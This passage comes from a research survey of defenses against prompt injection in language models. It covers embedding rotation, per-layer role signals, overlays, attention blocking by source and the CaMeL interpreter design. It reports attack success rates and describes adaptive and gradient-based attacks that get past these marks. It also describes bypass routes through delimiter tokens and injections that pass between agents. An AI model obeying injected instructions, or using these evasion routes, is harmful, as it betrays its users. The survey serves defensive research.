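(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

A pair of entries such as (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length but is at a right angle to the original. Every word therefore has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, but the model has to be fine-tuned to use it.

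The researchers applied ASIDE to six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions. The training data contained no attacks, so any protection had to come from the rotation. For comparison, they trained the same models with reserved delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data.

On BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, ASIDE lowered the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% for ordinary text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On the attacks from *StruQ*, the average fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. Segment embeddings were barely better than delimiters in these tests.

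The averages hide large differences between models. On the *StruQ* attacks, the success rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Success rates also changed less for attacks typed by the user than for attacks hidden in documents. One test of user-typed attacks used Tensor Trust, and *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) later reported three defects in the code ASIDE used for that test.

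Zverev and colleagues also used the SEP benchmark, which adds an unrelated request either to the instructions or to the data. The separation score is

S = (requests answered in the instructions but not in the data) / (requests answered in the instructions)

ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 points. The largest gain was in Mistral 7B, but that model also answered fewer of the requests in the instructions, which it should answer. That rate fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. It also fell for Llama 3.1 8B, from 70.3% to 63.0%, but rose for Qwen3 8B, from 58.9% to 66.3%.

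In another experiment, the researchers gave the injected words instruction embeddings and left the rest of the data rotated. The model then obeyed the injection almost twice as often, so the rotation itself affects whether an attack succeeds. All the attacks in the study were fixed in advance.

### A signal at every layer

A mark in the embeddings may fade as the model processes the text. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a role vector again at every layer:

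**x**′_ij = **x**_ij + **s**_j(k_i)

Here **x**_ij is the hidden state of token *i* at the input of layer *j*, and k_i is the token's privilege level. Instructions, data and the model's own output each have a level, and each layer has its own vector for each level. For Llama 3.1 8B, this adds about 400,000 parameters, or 0.005% of the model's size.

The researchers trained three base models on examples with injections, using either ordinary fine-tuning or the DPO method from SecAlign. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time with any way of marking roles, so only the gradient-based attack, GCG, showed a clear difference:

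| Model | Training | Reserved delimiters | Segment embeddings | Signal at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

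This is a fairly strong test because GCG optimized its text against each protected model. But it ran for only 50 steps on the fine-tuned models and 200 on the DPO models, and its results improved with more steps, so a longer attack might succeed more often. Repeating the signal generally reduced answer quality only slightly. The main exception was the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose answer quality fell by 4.2%. Kariyappa and Suh tested only single exchanges, not agents.

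Penman's method, called a semantic overlay, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small trained network at every layer but the first changes the hidden states of the tokens that the software marks:

**h** ← **h** + f_j(**h**)

The change depends on the hidden state **h**, whereas Kariyappa and Suh add the same vector to every token with the same privilege. Penman trained the networks to make Qwen3.5 9B answer as it would have if the injected instruction had not been there, then compared several defenses trained on the same data:

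| Defense | SEP separation | Trusted extra requests answered | Tensor Trust attacks that succeeded | *StruQ* attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning, no marker | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| Fine-tuning, reserved delimiters | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Same vector for every marked token | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| Overlay | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% | 0.5% |

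Reserved delimiters did almost as well as the overlay against attacks. The main difference was that the fine-tuned models ignored about a third of the extra requests from a trusted source, which made them less useful. They had apparently learned, in part, to ignore extra requests wherever they appeared, which is another shortcut. But fine-tuning also changed the models' weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the overlay's advantage comes from marking each token or from leaving the weights alone.

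On AgentDojo, the overlay lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 12.8% to 0.0%. It was weaker against adaptive attacks, where an attacker who cannot remove the mark can still look for text that makes the model ignore it. When another model revised the injections, 10.8% succeeded, compared with 97% without the overlay. GCG succeeded on 72% of 50 examples, and adversarial training of the overlay reduced this to 14%.

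### Blocking attention by source

Labels can also limit which tokens attend to each other. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, add a segment embedding and then adjust the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* according to their sources, r_i and r_j:

a_ij = **q**_i · **k**_j / √d + B(r_i, r_j)

The table *B* is the same at every layer. Its entries start at zero for most pairs, but at a large negative number when a token from the user or the model attends to untrusted text. An adjustment of −5, for example, would multiply a token's attention weight by less than 0.01 before the weights are scaled to sum to one. The researchers report attack success rates near zero on four benchmarks, resistance to white-box attacks, and answers about as good as the original model's.

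However, in their training examples, the researchers labeled the injected instruction as untrusted and the rest of the document as trusted. A real application cannot do this because the location of the attack is unknown. The researchers suggest labeling all outside text as untrusted, but the model might then be unable to read the email it has to summarize.

Delimiters could also let an attacker's instruction bypass the block. The table does not restrict tokens labeled as system text, on the assumption that they always come before untrusted text. In the email example, the closing marker and the template tokens come after the email. If the software labeled them as system text, they could take in the attacker's instruction and pass it to the reply. Preventing this would require restricting them like other trusted tokens, which would also block a route by which the model might summarize the email.

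### Do the marks last, and can style override them?

Zverev and colleagues trained probes at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the examples, they replaced the data with another instruction so that the probes could not rely on the words alone. With ASIDE, the probes started perfectly accurate and stayed more accurate than those for the other methods through the rest of the model. With segment embeddings, the probes also started perfectly accurate, but in later layers their accuracy fell to about the same level as with ordinary delimiters.

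One possible reason is that rescaling weakens a small vector added at the start if the rest of the hidden state grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore let their model learn how strongly to scale the added vector. Kariyappa and Suh's method adds the signal again at every layer, which may explain why it resisted GCG better than segment embeddings did.

A model may still represent parts of an injected command as instructions even when the command's tokens carry a lasting mark. Zverev and colleagues found a direction in the hidden states that usually distinguishes instructions from other text. In the model with ordinary delimiters, 39% of the tokens in injected commands fell on the instruction side. ASIDE's rotation reduced this to 15%.

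Ye and colleagues found that style often outweighs role tags, but no published study appears to have applied their role probes to any of these methods. To do so, researchers could train the probes on neutral text with each label, then take an email that sounds like a user's request and measure its Userness at every layer under delimiters, ASIDE and repeated role vectors. If Userness stayed low only with the per-token marks, those marks would be doing something that tags cannot. The researchers should also measure the closing marker, because it may gather the email's content without its label. ASIDE gives every special token an instruction embedding, even those that follow data.

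The closest existing evidence comes from another of Penman's experiments, in which overlays marked pieces of code as Python, JavaScript, Ruby or C when they were in a different language. When asked to name the language, the model always gave the overlay's, and when asked to copy the code, it wrote the copy in the overlay's language 97% of the time. A mark can therefore override what the text itself shows, at least when the model is specifically trained to follow the mark. However, the experiment did not test text written to override the mark.

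Stronger marks would not help if an agent copies the attacker's sentence into its own notes. The model wrote the copy's tokens, so software that labels text only by who produced it would treat the sentence as the model's own. To prevent this, the software would have to track which outputs depend on untrusted text.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Some systems do this tracking outside the model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. It assumes that a model may be fooled and limits the consequences. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts, which would handle the email example as follows:

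1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, has it summarized and shows the summary to the user.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of which values came from the email, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

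The attacker's sentence may mislead the quarantined model, but the program has no step that forwards a bank statement, and the sentence cannot add one. If the user had instead asked the assistant to send a document to an address given in the email, the interpreter would have a record that the address came from untrusted text and could block the call. Neither protection depends on how a model handles delimiters.

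The main published test of CaMeL used *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or sandwiching, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as other agents.

The drop in completed tasks can be much larger when the tasks are more open-ended. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested system-level defenses on agents running GPT-4o mini. These defenses resisted adaptive attacks better than defenses that only change the prompt or filter the text, but agents using them completed very few harmless tasks on AgentDyn. Some of those tasks require steps that depend on instructions in a tool result, and a plan written before the agent has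 read anything cannot include such steps. If the agent can revise the plan, untrusted text can influence it again.

Limiting actions also does not make the content reliable. In the email example, the quarantined model could still write that the delivery had been canceled, and the user might act on that. The policies must also be right, since the interpreter will allow any harmful call they permit. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* points out that injections can cross from one agent to another. If the first agent copies text from a database into a request to a second agent, the second may treat the attacker's words as a trusted request unless a record of their source is passed along with them.

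Zverev et al. and Penman both see system designs as a complement to marks inside the model. In CaMeL, for instance, the quarantined model could use a per-token mark to treat the attacker's sentence as text to summarize. If the mark failed, the interpreter would still block unauthorized calls.
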